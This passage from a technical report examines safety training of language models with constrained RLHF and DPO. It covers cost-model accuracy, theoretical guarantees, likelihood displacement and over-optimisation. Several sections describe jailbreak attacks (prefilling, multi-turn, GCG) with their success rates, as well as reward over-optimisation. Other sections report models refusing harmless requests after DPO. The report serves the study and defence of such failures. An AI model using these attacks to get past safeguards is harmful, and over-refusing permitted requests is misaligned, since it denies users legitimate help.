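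Adding prompts doesn't solve this, because each response's weight is relative only to the other responses to the same prompt. A developer also can't simply reweight the preference dataset, because with two responses per prompt the limit is $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

When the sample is too small, the prediction usually understates how much a large $\lambda$ lowers the cost. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest cost in the sample, but the ideal policy may favour even safer responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that the calculated $\lambda$ was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, particularly for large margins. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large margins.

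The prediction can also err in the dangerous direction, by underestimating the policy's cost. Suppose the reference policy gives a very helpful but harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and $\lambda$ is low enough for the ideal policy to favour it. A sample of 128 responses would include that response only about 1.3% of the time, so the predicted cost would usually be too low.

After training, a developer could replace the softmax weights with weights proportional to the network's own $\rho(y)$, which is easy to compute for any response. The estimate would describe the trained network rather than the ideal policy, but the limit of $\ln n$ would still apply. By then the developer could also generate responses from the network and score those, so reweighting is mainly useful for choosing $\lambda$ before training.

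### How well the predictions worked

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on Alpaca-7B. They used MoCAN's sample of 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored with the Safe RLHF team's reward and cost models. They chose eight margins, from −1.4 to 5.4, and calculated a $\lambda$ for each. A negative margin allows the average cost to rise. All eight calculations used the same scored responses, whereas training each model took about 15 hours on one graphics processor.

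To measure the actual improvement, they generated two responses from each trained model to every distinct prompt in the test set and scored them with the same cost model used for the predictions. They calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which here meant resampling the measured results 1,000 times and recording how much the average varied.

| λ | Predicted reduction in average cost | Measured reduction, 95% interval | Prediction inside the interval? |
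|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | Yes |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | No, 0.04 too low |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | No, 0.14 too low |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | Yes |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | Yes |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | At the upper end |

The predictions are good. Both misses are small, and in both the trained model improved slightly more than predicted. At the three highest values of $\lambda$, the predictions lie in the upper half of the interval, so these models may have improved slightly less than predicted.

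However, even a perfect prediction would only put the model exactly at its limit, because the predicted improvement equals the required margin by design. The whole interval lies above the required margin only at $\lambda = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 0.90$, the two cases where the prediction was wrong. At the strictest margin, the whole interval lies just below the required 5.4. Huang and colleagues fairly describe the constraints as "nearly satisfied".

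The reason the predictions worked so well is also unclear. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used to train these models, a gap of 1 in combined score gives the higher-scoring response 22,000 times the weight of the other. The gaps must often have been larger than that, because a weighted average can't be 5.39 below the ordinary average unless some of the sampled costs are at least that far below it. So for many prompts the prediction probably depended on one response, the best of the 128. The ideal policy could be safer than predicted, and if the trained networks also fell short of the ideal policy, the two errors would partly cancel. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the procedure chooses a suitable $\lambda$ than that the trained network behaves like the ideal policy.

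### When the cost model is wrong

Reweighting treats the cost model's scores as correct. A theorem by Huang and colleagues bounds the effect of errors in those scores. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in the cost model's estimate of the difference in true cost between two responses to the same prompt, both drawn from the reference policy. The ideal policy for the learned scores then improves on the reference policy by at least the required margin minus an amount of order $\varepsilon$.

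The appendix gives the constant that "of order" leaves out. In the notation used here, the guarantee is

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; b - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\left(1 + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho^2]}\,\right).$$

The quantity under the square root is closely related to the effective sample size. In a large sample it is roughly $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, and it is never smaller than $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. So the possible shortfall grows at least as fast as the following figures:

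| KL divergence from the reference policy | Shortfall the theorem allows, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 ε |
| 4.85 | 8.7 ε |
| 10 | 106 ε |

If the cost model is typically off by 1 point, a policy at a divergence of 4.85 could fall short of its margin by 8.7 points or more without contradicting the theorem. That is more than the largest margin in the MoCAN experiment, which was 5.4. The shortfall can be much larger than the typical error because $\varepsilon$ measures errors on the reference policy's responses, while the new policy may concentrate on the rare responses where the cost model is most wrong.

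The theorem assumes that the best policy under the true costs also satisfies the constraint under the learned costs. Du and colleagues correctly object that this is hard to verify, but the proof requires the assumption only for its guarantee about helpfulness, not for its guarantee about the safety margin.

### Data coverage

Other theorems use the preference data to bound the errors. These bounds require an assumption about how costs vary between responses. Wachi and colleagues assume that the true cost is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Learning the cost then means estimating the weights, and the data determine some weights much more precisely than others.

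Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the list of features and $\Sigma$ for a matrix that adds up how much the features differ within the stored pairs, plus a small constant. The possible error in a response's cost is proportional to

$$U(x,y) = \sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\phi(x,y)}.$$

For example, suppose there are two features, one for violent content and one for dangerous medical advice. The stored pairs contribute 10,000 to the diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ for violence and 4 to the entry for medical advice, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. A response about violence then has $U = 1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, and a response with medical advice has $U = 1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, so the possible error is 50 times larger for medical advice. Adding another 10,000 pairs about violence would not reduce the possible error for medical advice.

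Theorists call this data coverage. A dataset covers a policy well if it varies enough in the features that matter for the policy's responses. When coverage is good, the possible error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

### The factor exponential in 1/β

Suppose a policy trained with SACPO stays within the limit according to the learned cost function. Wachi and colleagues show that, with high probability, its true average cost exceeds the limit by no more than

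$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[U_c\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\Gamma}{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \Gamma = \alpha\,(U_r + \lambda^* U_c) + |\lambda^* - \hat\lambda|\,B.$$

Here $U_r$ and $U_c$ are the coverage measures for reward and cost, $\lambda^*$ is the best multiplier, $\hat\lambda$ is the one the developer used, and $B$ limits the size of the feature weights. The value of $\alpha$ depends on the number of features and the required confidence level. The average is over the responses of $\pi^*$, the unknown ideal policy under the true scores.

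The exponential makes this limit extremely sensitive to the error term $\Gamma$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error term of 0.1 multiplies the possible violation by about 7, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 22,000. Even with perfect scores, choosing $\hat\lambda = 2$ when the best value is 1 makes $\Gamma$ equal to $B$. If $B$ is 1, the factor is about 485 million.

Du and colleagues criticise this result because the gap between $\lambda^*$ and $\hat\lambda$ can be unbounded. Wachi and colleagues confine both multipliers to a fixed interval, but that interval becomes very wide if even the safest available policy is barely within the cost limit.

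The exponential factor is a product of the way the proof works. Small errors in the scores become large differences in probability after division by $\beta$, so replacing an average over the trained policy's responses with an average over $\pi^*$ is expensive. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, keep the average over the learned policy and so avoid the factor. Their problem is to maximise the benefit to one group while guaranteeing a minimum to another, which becomes the safety constraint after a change of sign. They show that, with high probability,

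$$\text{violation} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\max} + \frac{LR}{T+1}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the error in the learned score for every possible response, so the average error is also at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$, however far the policy has moved from its reference. The second term comes from stopping the search for $\lambda$ after $T$ steps, where $R$ is the largest $\lambda$ allowed and $L$ measures how quickly the average score changes with $\lambda$.

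A cautious version of the algorithm tightens the limit by $\varepsilon_{\max}$ before looking for $\lambda$, and the resulting policy then satisfies the true constraint with high probability. If the tightened limit can't be met, the algorithm stops without returning a policy.

The error formulas in both papers still contain another exponential factor, which grows with the largest possible score. This factor arises because people almost always agree on which of two responses is worse when one is far more harmful, so their answers contain little information about how large the difference is.

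### Trying to compute a limit

The numbers for a test come from an experiment by Latham and Moharrami on PKU-SafeRLHF. They used about 74,000 training comparisons and turned each prompt and response into 768 features with a standard text encoder. Their policy could only choose between the two stored responses to each prompt, and it maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. According to the learned scores, the reference policy fell short of that minimum by 0.24, while the learned policy fell short by 0.0006 on training prompts and met it on test prompts. They point out that these scores can't establish that the true constraint is met.

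The largest fitted weights had a norm of about 116. If we take this as the size limit $B$, the factor for extreme scores is roughly $10^{101}$. The error formula then reaches its cap of $2B$, or 232, so the theorem's bound on the violation is at least 232, almost a thousand times the shortfall the algorithm was meant to remove. Latham and Moharrami also derive tighter versions that might do better. But if we take an unspecified constant as 1, the simplest formula would still give an error of about 8 even if the factor for extreme scores had its smallest possible value, 4.

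The theorem by Du and colleagues has a more basic problem, which is that it treats every prompt-response pair as a separate feature, so a label for one response gives no information about any other. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and nearly all of a policy's responses will be absent from the data. For such a policy, the coverage terms add up to at least twice the largest cost the theorem permits, even before including an unspecified constant. No policy could exceed a limit of zero by that much, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible violation of that limit.

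Du and colleagues also analyse a version that collects new comparisons as it trains. This removes the dependence on coverage, but the method is no longer offline. The remaining error becomes small only when there are far more training rounds than possible prompt-response combinations.

The obstacles differ from one theorem to the next:

| Theorem | Policy it covers | Main obstacle to using it |
|---|---|---|
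| Huang and colleagues | Ideal policy for the learned scores | True costs are needed to find ε, and the constant grows with KL divergence |
| Wachi and colleagues | Ideal policy for the learned scores | Requires the unknown best policy and best λ |
| Latham and Moharrami | Ideal policy for the learned scores, with exact averages | Computable, but far too loose on real data |
| Du and colleagues | One chosen at random from all training rounds | Responses outside the data make the limit meaningless |

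None of these theorems covers the network that a developer would release. The first three describe an ideal policy. The fourth describes an algorithm that searches only policies with limited implied scores, a restriction that Du and colleagues dropped in their experiments. They mention another method, CAID, whose analysis addresses the gap between ideal policies and trained networks, but only by assuming that the gap is limited.

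The linear assumption is a further weakness. Latham and Moharrami warn that their error formula doesn't automatically apply to neural reward models trained as a whole. Fitting a linear layer on top of a fixed encoder gives the model the form the formula assumes, but the true cost may not be linear in the encoder's features. If it isn't, some error will remain however much preference data the developers collect.

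### What the theorems are useful for

The theorems still imply that developers should collect labels for the kinds of response the trained policy is likely to give, since more labels for familiar responses may not help. They also imply that a small $\beta$ is risky, because it lets the policy move further towards responses whose scores may be wrong. In simulations by Latham and Moharrami with 100 prompts, 10 possible responses to each and known true scores, violations fell towards zero as the number of comparisons grew to 3,000, as the theory predicts when its assumptions hold.

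Developers can also tighten the limit without using the theoretical error. In the MoCAN experiment, the lower end of the measured interval was never more than 0.44 below the prediction, so aiming for a margin half a point larger would probably have put all eight intervals above their original targets, as measured by that cost model.

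## How far do trained policies drift from their data?

The predictions in the previous section describe an ideal policy, but a trained network can differ from it substantially. A DPO-style loss controls only how likely the two responses in a pair are relative to each other, so both can become less likely while a response that appears in no training pair becomes more likely. Whether this makes the model more harmful depends on what that response is.

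### How an unseen response gains probability

As policies A and B showed earlier, two models can have the same DPO loss but differ greatly in safety. Training can also push a model towards the harmful policy, because the network uses shared features to represent different responses.

To see how, treat each response as a single token. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers $h$, called the hidden state, and every possible response has a list $W$ of the same length. The product $h\cdot W$ is the response's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To widen the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$. The score of any other response $z$ then changes in proportion to

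$$W_z\cdot(W_w - W_l).$$

Suppose $W$ has two entries, one for refusing and one for detail. The preferred response is a refusal with an explanation, $(3, 1)$, and the rejected one is a curt refusal, $(3, 0)$. A third response, $(-3, 4)$, gives detailed harmful instructions and is in no training pair. The two refusals have the same entry for refusing, so their difference is $(0, 1)$, and training on this pair only teaches the model to give more detail. Each full step adds 1 to the score of the explained refusal, 0 to the curt one and 4 to the harmful instructions, which have the most detail.

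| | Before training | After half a step | After a full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with explanation (preferred) | 40% | 26% | 9% |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| Harmful instructions (in no pair) | 20% | 58% | 88% |
| DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.644 |

The loss falls because the explained refusal is now 2.7 times as likely as the curt one. The example exaggerates the effect, since real training also raises the preferred response's score directly by changing the lists $W$.

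Contradictory labels constrain the policy even less. Suppose one annotator prefers the first of two refusals and another prefers the second. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a policy can then minimise the DPO loss by splitting its probability evenly between the two refusals or by putting it all on a third response. They also trained a small network on one preference between two paths through a toy decision tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss, all moved substantial probability to paths outside the pair.

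### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiments trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but it moved to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the words that gained. After 5 training steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, but by step 25 nearly all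 the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". The harm from displacement can therefore depend on when training stops.

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained them to refuse more. They used about 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and kept 85% for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts.

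In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, as in the invented example. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals did the same damage. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the result. Mismatched data can't explain it either, because the models generated the stored responses themselves. However, Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which training stayed stable, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

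### Over-optimisation

Drift can also improve a policy at first and then make it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for methods that use a separate reward model. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label training data for a second, imperfect reward model. They then optimised policies against the imperfect model and tracked the gold score, which fell when they optimised too much.

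DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose, peaked and fell. A curve from Gao and colleagues' work fitted the results well:

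$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. With a weak KL penalty, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model drifted furthest, and IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two losses.

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs helped much in identifying the best models, so a developer can't rely on the loss to find the peak. These experiments measured the quality of summaries, so they don't show that harm follows the same curve.

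### What drift does to models trained for safety

Later work on safety training finds displacement without the collapse in refusals. *Suan* compares several losses on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. In Gemma-2, the model whose training the paper plots, preferred responses became markedly less likely under DPO and SafeDPO. The table averages the published results over all eight models. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

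| Training | Harmful responses on AdvBench | Refusals on OR-Bench | Quality on AlpacaEval, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 42.6% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 5.6% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 1.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| IPO | 22.6% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| Suan | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO and SafeDPO greatly reduced harm, but the models also refused many harmless requests and wrote worse answers. Some of the low harm rates are weak evidence of safety because the model's text had degraded, and incoherent text rarely contains usable harmful instructions.

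The result probably differs from Razin and colleagues' because the starting models and preference pairs were different. The models in *Suan* often complied with harmful requests, and many of the pairs clearly contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. Razin and colleagues' models already refused most harmful requests, so training could remove more refusals, and the responses in most of their pairs did not differ in safety. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference.

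Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, explain why DPO may never make a safe response likely. The strength of its push on a pair of safe and harmful responses is

$$\frac{\rho(y_{\text{harmful}})^\beta}{\rho(y_{\text{safe}})^\beta + \rho(y_{\text{harmful}})^\beta}.$$

The gradient weight is 0.5 at the start of training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, it drops to about 0.007 once the ratio of the safe response's probability to the harmful one's has grown by a factor of $e^{10}$. That growth can come entirely from making the harmful response less likely, and by then training does very little to make the safe response more likely.

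In experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, DPO mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. Under prefilling attacks, which insert the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model continue, the DPO models gave the tokens of a safe response even less probability than the original models did. DPO still lowered the success rate of these attacks on Llama from 55% to 21%, but supervised training on refusals lowered it to 7%.

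Training can also produce excellent metrics without changing the model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had given. The training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. The test was small, but a model that had learned to refuse reliably would have refused some of them.

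The usual accuracy metric makes this possible because it counts a pair as correct if the preferred response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began. A refusal whose odds rise from one in a billion to one in a million counts as a success, even though the model will still almost never give it.

### Measuring drift

**KL divergence** is the most common measure of drift. To estimate it, a developer averages $\ln\rho(y)$ over responses generated from the new policy. DPO doesn't need these responses, so the developer has to generate them separately.

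KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a policy gives some rare responses far more often. Suppose a trained policy gives harmful responses 1% of the time, and the reference policy gave them one time in a million. If all other responses become less likely by the same proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.08. A sample of 100 responses from the trained policy would contain no harmful ones more than a third of the time, so an estimate based on it would miss the change.

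KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is good. Zhao and colleagues found that the method with the largest divergence from the original model was also the most resistant to prefilling attacks. They computed the divergence token by token on the training data, which takes less compute than generating responses but leaves out text the new policy generates.

Computing the **log-probabilities of stored responses** takes only one pass over the dataset. They reveal displacement, but not which responses gained the lost probability. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the preferred responses lost 48 units of log-probability on average in Llama and 59 in Gemma. For a response of 100 tokens, a loss of 48 makes each token about 38% less likely on average. Training on a carefully filtered part of the data instead still lowered the log-probabilities of preferred responses by 28 and 46 units,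 but refusal rates rose. A developer who looked only at the log-probabilities might have accepted or rejected both versions.

Preferred responses are expected to lose some log-probability whenever a policy improves. Rafailov and colleagues note that if the reference policy has learned to imitate these responses, as is common, the average loss approximates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, and it grows as the new policy moves away from the reference policy. In their summarisation experiments, win rates rose at first as this quantity grew and fell only later.

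**Distances in an embedding space** use the network's hidden states instead of its probabilities. One such measure, the CHES score, is meant to predict displacement before training. Add up the hidden states over all the tokens of the preferred response to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A high CHES score means that the network represents the two responses similarly. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset. Training on higher-scoring groups always produced more displacement, and training on the lowest-scoring groups made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. The CHES score doesn't show which responses will gain probability, so it can't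 distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement.

Another approach is to measure how far training moves the hidden states along a direction associated with safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) finds that this shift correlates, prompt by prompt, with the loss of safe behaviour. The study measures the shift at the last token before the response, where the choice between refusing and complying seems to be concentrated. Measuring only there could miss a response that starts with a refusal and turns harmful later. The correlation also comes from one kind of safety loss, so a developer would have to check whether it holds for models trained on preference data.

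### When the prompts change instead

All of these measures concern how responses change on a fixed set of prompts. After release, the mix of prompts can change too. If prompts of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all requests and the policy answers a share $v_k$ of them harmfully, then

$$\text{violation rate} = \sum_k w_k\,v_k.$$

Drift in responses changes the rates $v_k$, and drift in prompts changes the shares $w_k$. Razin and colleagues compared the same prompts before and after training, so the fall in refusals they found is drift in responses.

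The best evidence on how a change in prompts affects safety comes from testing one policy on several prompt sets. *Suan* reports that its DPO version of Mistral-12B gave harmful responses to 4.7% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, 6.3% in HarmBench, 9.6% in AdvBench and 18.4% in Malicious Instruct. All four sets contain harmful requests, so even a change in the requests' style or topic can affect how often the policy responds harmfully.

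DPO can make a model more resistant to a single-request attack without making it more resistant to attacks spread over several turns. Zhao and colleagues tested multi-turn attacks that start with harmless questions and approach the harmful one over 2 to 10 turns. On Llama-3-8B, these succeeded 52.1% of the time both before and after DPO. The same training reduced the success rate of GCG, which appends an optimised string to a single request, from 30.7% to 13.3%. The researchers suggest that one possible reason for the difference is the absence of long conversations from the training data. On Gemma, DPO did reduce the success rate of multi-turn attacks, from 55.4% to 44.6%.

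If 5% of attacks on a released model use several turns and the rest use GCG, these Llama figures give an overall success rate of about 15%. If attackers learn what works and half of them switch to several turns, the rate rises to about 33%, even though the model and its KL divergence on the training prompts stay the same. The two studies used fixed test sets rather than requests from real users over time, so they show how sensitive the rate is to the prompts, but not how quickly it would change in practice.

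### Remedies and what they cost

In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the final KL divergence clearly depended on $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$, which means a stronger KL penalty, led to less over-optimisation. But a stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can improve, and the models with the tightest limits did not reach the best win rates.

The evidence for safety training is less encouraging. *Suan* finds that changing $\beta$ in DPO or SafeDPO did not predictably keep Llama-3.1 close to its reference, and that DPO's text quality collapsed at $\beta = 0.01$. The two results are compatible because *Suan* compares models by their benchmark scores, which need not track KL divergence. In DPO, $\beta$ also affects the loss only through the gap between stored responses, so it does not directly control anything else.

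The loss proposed in *Suan* adds a penalty for changing the probability of either stored response:

$$\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}} \ln\cosh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\rho(y)\right).$$

The penalty is zero when the probabilities of both responses in a pair stay the same, and it grows when either rises or falls. It uses quantities that DPO already computes, so it adds almost no computation to training. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 31.7% with DPO to 4.0%, but harmful responses on AdvBench doubled from 5.6% to 11.2%. Suan also changes how much weight each pair gets, so the penalty may not be the only cause of these changes. The penalty acts only on stored responses, so the probabilities of other responses stay the same only if the network generalises that way.

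Adding a supervised loss term, $-\eta\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)$ with weight $\eta$, rewards the model for making the preferred response likely in absolute terms. Razin and colleagues found that this prevented the fall in refusals, and the preferred responses gained 20 to 29 units of log-probability instead of losing 48 to 59. The weight needed some tuning, since the best value was ten times larger for Gemma than for Llama.

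Refusal rates rose further when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or fewer than 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Computing the scores takes little compute, but a developer who also wants the model to learn about many kinds of harm may not be able to discard so much data.

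Zhao and colleagues' method, DOOR, combines supervised training on refusals, including refusals that follow the start of a harmful answer, with a separate term that makes harmful responses less likely. On Llama, prefilling attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against DOOR and 21.0% against DPO, and the DOOR model refused fewer prompts on a test of excessive caution. Multi-turn attacks still succeeded 48.9% of the time. On Gemma, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against DOOR (52.5%) than against DPO (44.6%), so better resistance to prefilling did not carry over to multi-turn attacks.

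**Fresh responses.** A more direct remedy is to generate responses from the current policy, label them and continue training on them. Safe RLHF did this with human labels over three rounds. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that consulting a human or a reward model throughout training can greatly increase the cost. A cheaper option is to generate one batch before training and mix it with the existing data, but that batch becomes outdated as the policy changes.

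In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of the responses matters. They trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF. Attacks succeeded least often when each pair contained the best and worst of the model's own responses, as judged by a reward model. Using GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones and the model's own as the rejected ones gave some of the worst results. With those pairs, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell preferred from rejected responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned GPT-4o's style instead of what makes a response safe.

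Responses from other models are not always a problem. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from many different models, and found no displacement or loss of refusals. The lower learning rate they used for this data may have helped. Refusals and non-refusals both came from a mixture of models, so style was probably a poor guide to which response was preferred. The most useful pairs seem to differ clearly in safety and little in anything else.

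Fresh labels can also update the cost model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) first train a cost model on stored comparisons, then refine it with new labels while the policy trains. This requires fewer labels than collecting them all during training. Their method outperformed existing ones in safety and reward on general reinforcement learning tasks, but it also changes how the cost model learns, so the fresh labels may explain only part of the gain.

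As a model becomes safer over repeated rounds, more of its fresh pairs will consist of two refusals. Training on such pairs made Razin and colleagues' models less safe. A developer can drop them, but must then generate more responses to find useful pairs. If a cost model supplies the labels, its mistakes become part of the training data.

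## Can the cost model that shaped the policy also judge it?

Fresh responses from the finished policy must be scored for harm before they are useful as evidence. Most studies use a cost model for this, often the same one that guided training. Its scores can show whether the policy meets the safety constraint as that model measures it, but they can't reveal harm the model misses, which is the harm training is most likely to leave behind.

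### How accurate are cost models?

A Safe RLHF cost model learns from comparisons of harmfulness and from safe-or-unsafe labels, so developers can test it on held-out human judgements in two ways. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response that people found more harmful gets the higher cost. Classification accuracy is the share of responses for which the sign of the cost matches the human label. Dai and colleagues report both measures for the cost model from each of their three training rounds and for a "unified" cost model, which they trained on a balanced sample from all three rounds and used only for evaluation.

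| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Unified | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Ranking is harder because many pairs contain two responses that are similarly safe or similarly harmful. Classification accuracy dropped after the first round, when researchers began red-teaming (searching for prompts that drew out harmful answers). These prompts may have produced responses that were harder to classify.

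In each round, the team collected and labelled responses, trained the cost model, and then trained the policy against it. The accuracy figures for each round's cost model were therefore measured on responses collected before that round's policy training. They don't show how accurate the cost model is on responses from a policy that has learned to get low costs from it.

### Are the sizes of the costs right?

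Average costs and margins also depend on calibration, meaning the gap between two costs matches how often people find one response more harmful than the other, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Huang and colleagues describe miscalibration both in trained score models and in the log-probabilities that PECAN uses instead. They think inaccurate log-probabilities are the main reason PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN.

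Published figures suggest that Safe RLHF costs are too spread out. If every pair differed by the same amount, a calibrated cost model with a ranking accuracy of 74.5% would put the two responses only about 1.1 points apart. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, the costs of each policy's responses had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 points. That spread includes differences between prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but typical gaps within a pair are probably much larger than 1.1 points.

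Errors in the size of the costs can decide whether a policy passes, even when every cost has the correct sign. In the first example in this report, ninety safe responses had a cost of −5 and ten harmful ones had a cost of +20, for an average of −2.5. Suppose the cost model overstates how safe the ninety responses are, and their cost should be −2. The average is then +0.2 and the policy fails. The violation rate stays at 10% because it depends only on the sign of each cost, and no sign has changed.

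### The case against the Safe RLHF cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than calibration. They propose a rival method, CS-RLHF, with its own cost model, so they have an interest in the comparison. Their cost model is a version of Llama-2-7B-chat trained only to classify responses as safe or unsafe. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is the boundary between the two classes.

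Their theoretical objection is that comparisons can overwhelm the safety labels. Take two safe responses, one slightly more harmful than the other. The comparison pushes the second response's cost up relative to the first, while its label pushes the cost below zero. Five responses to a prompt give ten possible pairs but only five labels, so Pandit and colleagues give the comparisons twice the weight of the labels. They fix the safer response's cost at −0.9 and look for the cost $c$ of the other one that minimises the loss:

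$$\sigma(c) = 2\,\big(1 - \sigma(c + 0.9)\big).$$

The solution is about +0.1, so a response with a safe label ends up on the harmful side of the border.

This counterexample depends on two assumptions that don't match Safe RLHF. The first is its unequal weighting. In the loss used by Dai and colleagues, each comparison comes with the labels of both its responses, so a response that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times. With equal weights, the factor of 2 disappears and the solution is −0.45, which is safe. The second assumption is that the safer response's cost stays at −0.9. In real training both costs can move, and values such as −5 and −10 rank the two responses correctly while keeping both well below zero. The loss doesn't force comparisons and labels to conflict, though they still could if the network has limited capacity or the data is noisy.

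A second numerical example in the same paper seems to contain a mistake. It gives a large loss for a pair that the cost model has ranked and classified correctly, with costs of −0.9 for the safe response and 2.6 for the harmful one. The example puts the safe response in the Safe RLHF formula's position for the more harmful one. Swapping the two responses reduces the loss to about 0.44.

Dai and colleagues also found evidence for keeping the comparisons. When they replaced their cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, training improved harmlessness much less. The two teams used different data and classifiers, so neither result shows which kind of cost model is better in general.

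### Keywords and false alarms

The other objection is that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scores this response at 0.80, which counts as harmful, while the CS-RLHF model scores it at 0.05. The Safe RLHF model also gives a harmful score, 0.70, to a reply that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and advises against it.

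These examples don't show what caused the false alarms, because the cost model also reads the prompt, and both prompts ask for something suspicious. A better test would replace the alarming words without changing the meaning. If 0.80 is an unscaled cost, it is very close to the threshold on a scale where costs often exceed 10, so a slightly higher threshold would have prevented both errors.

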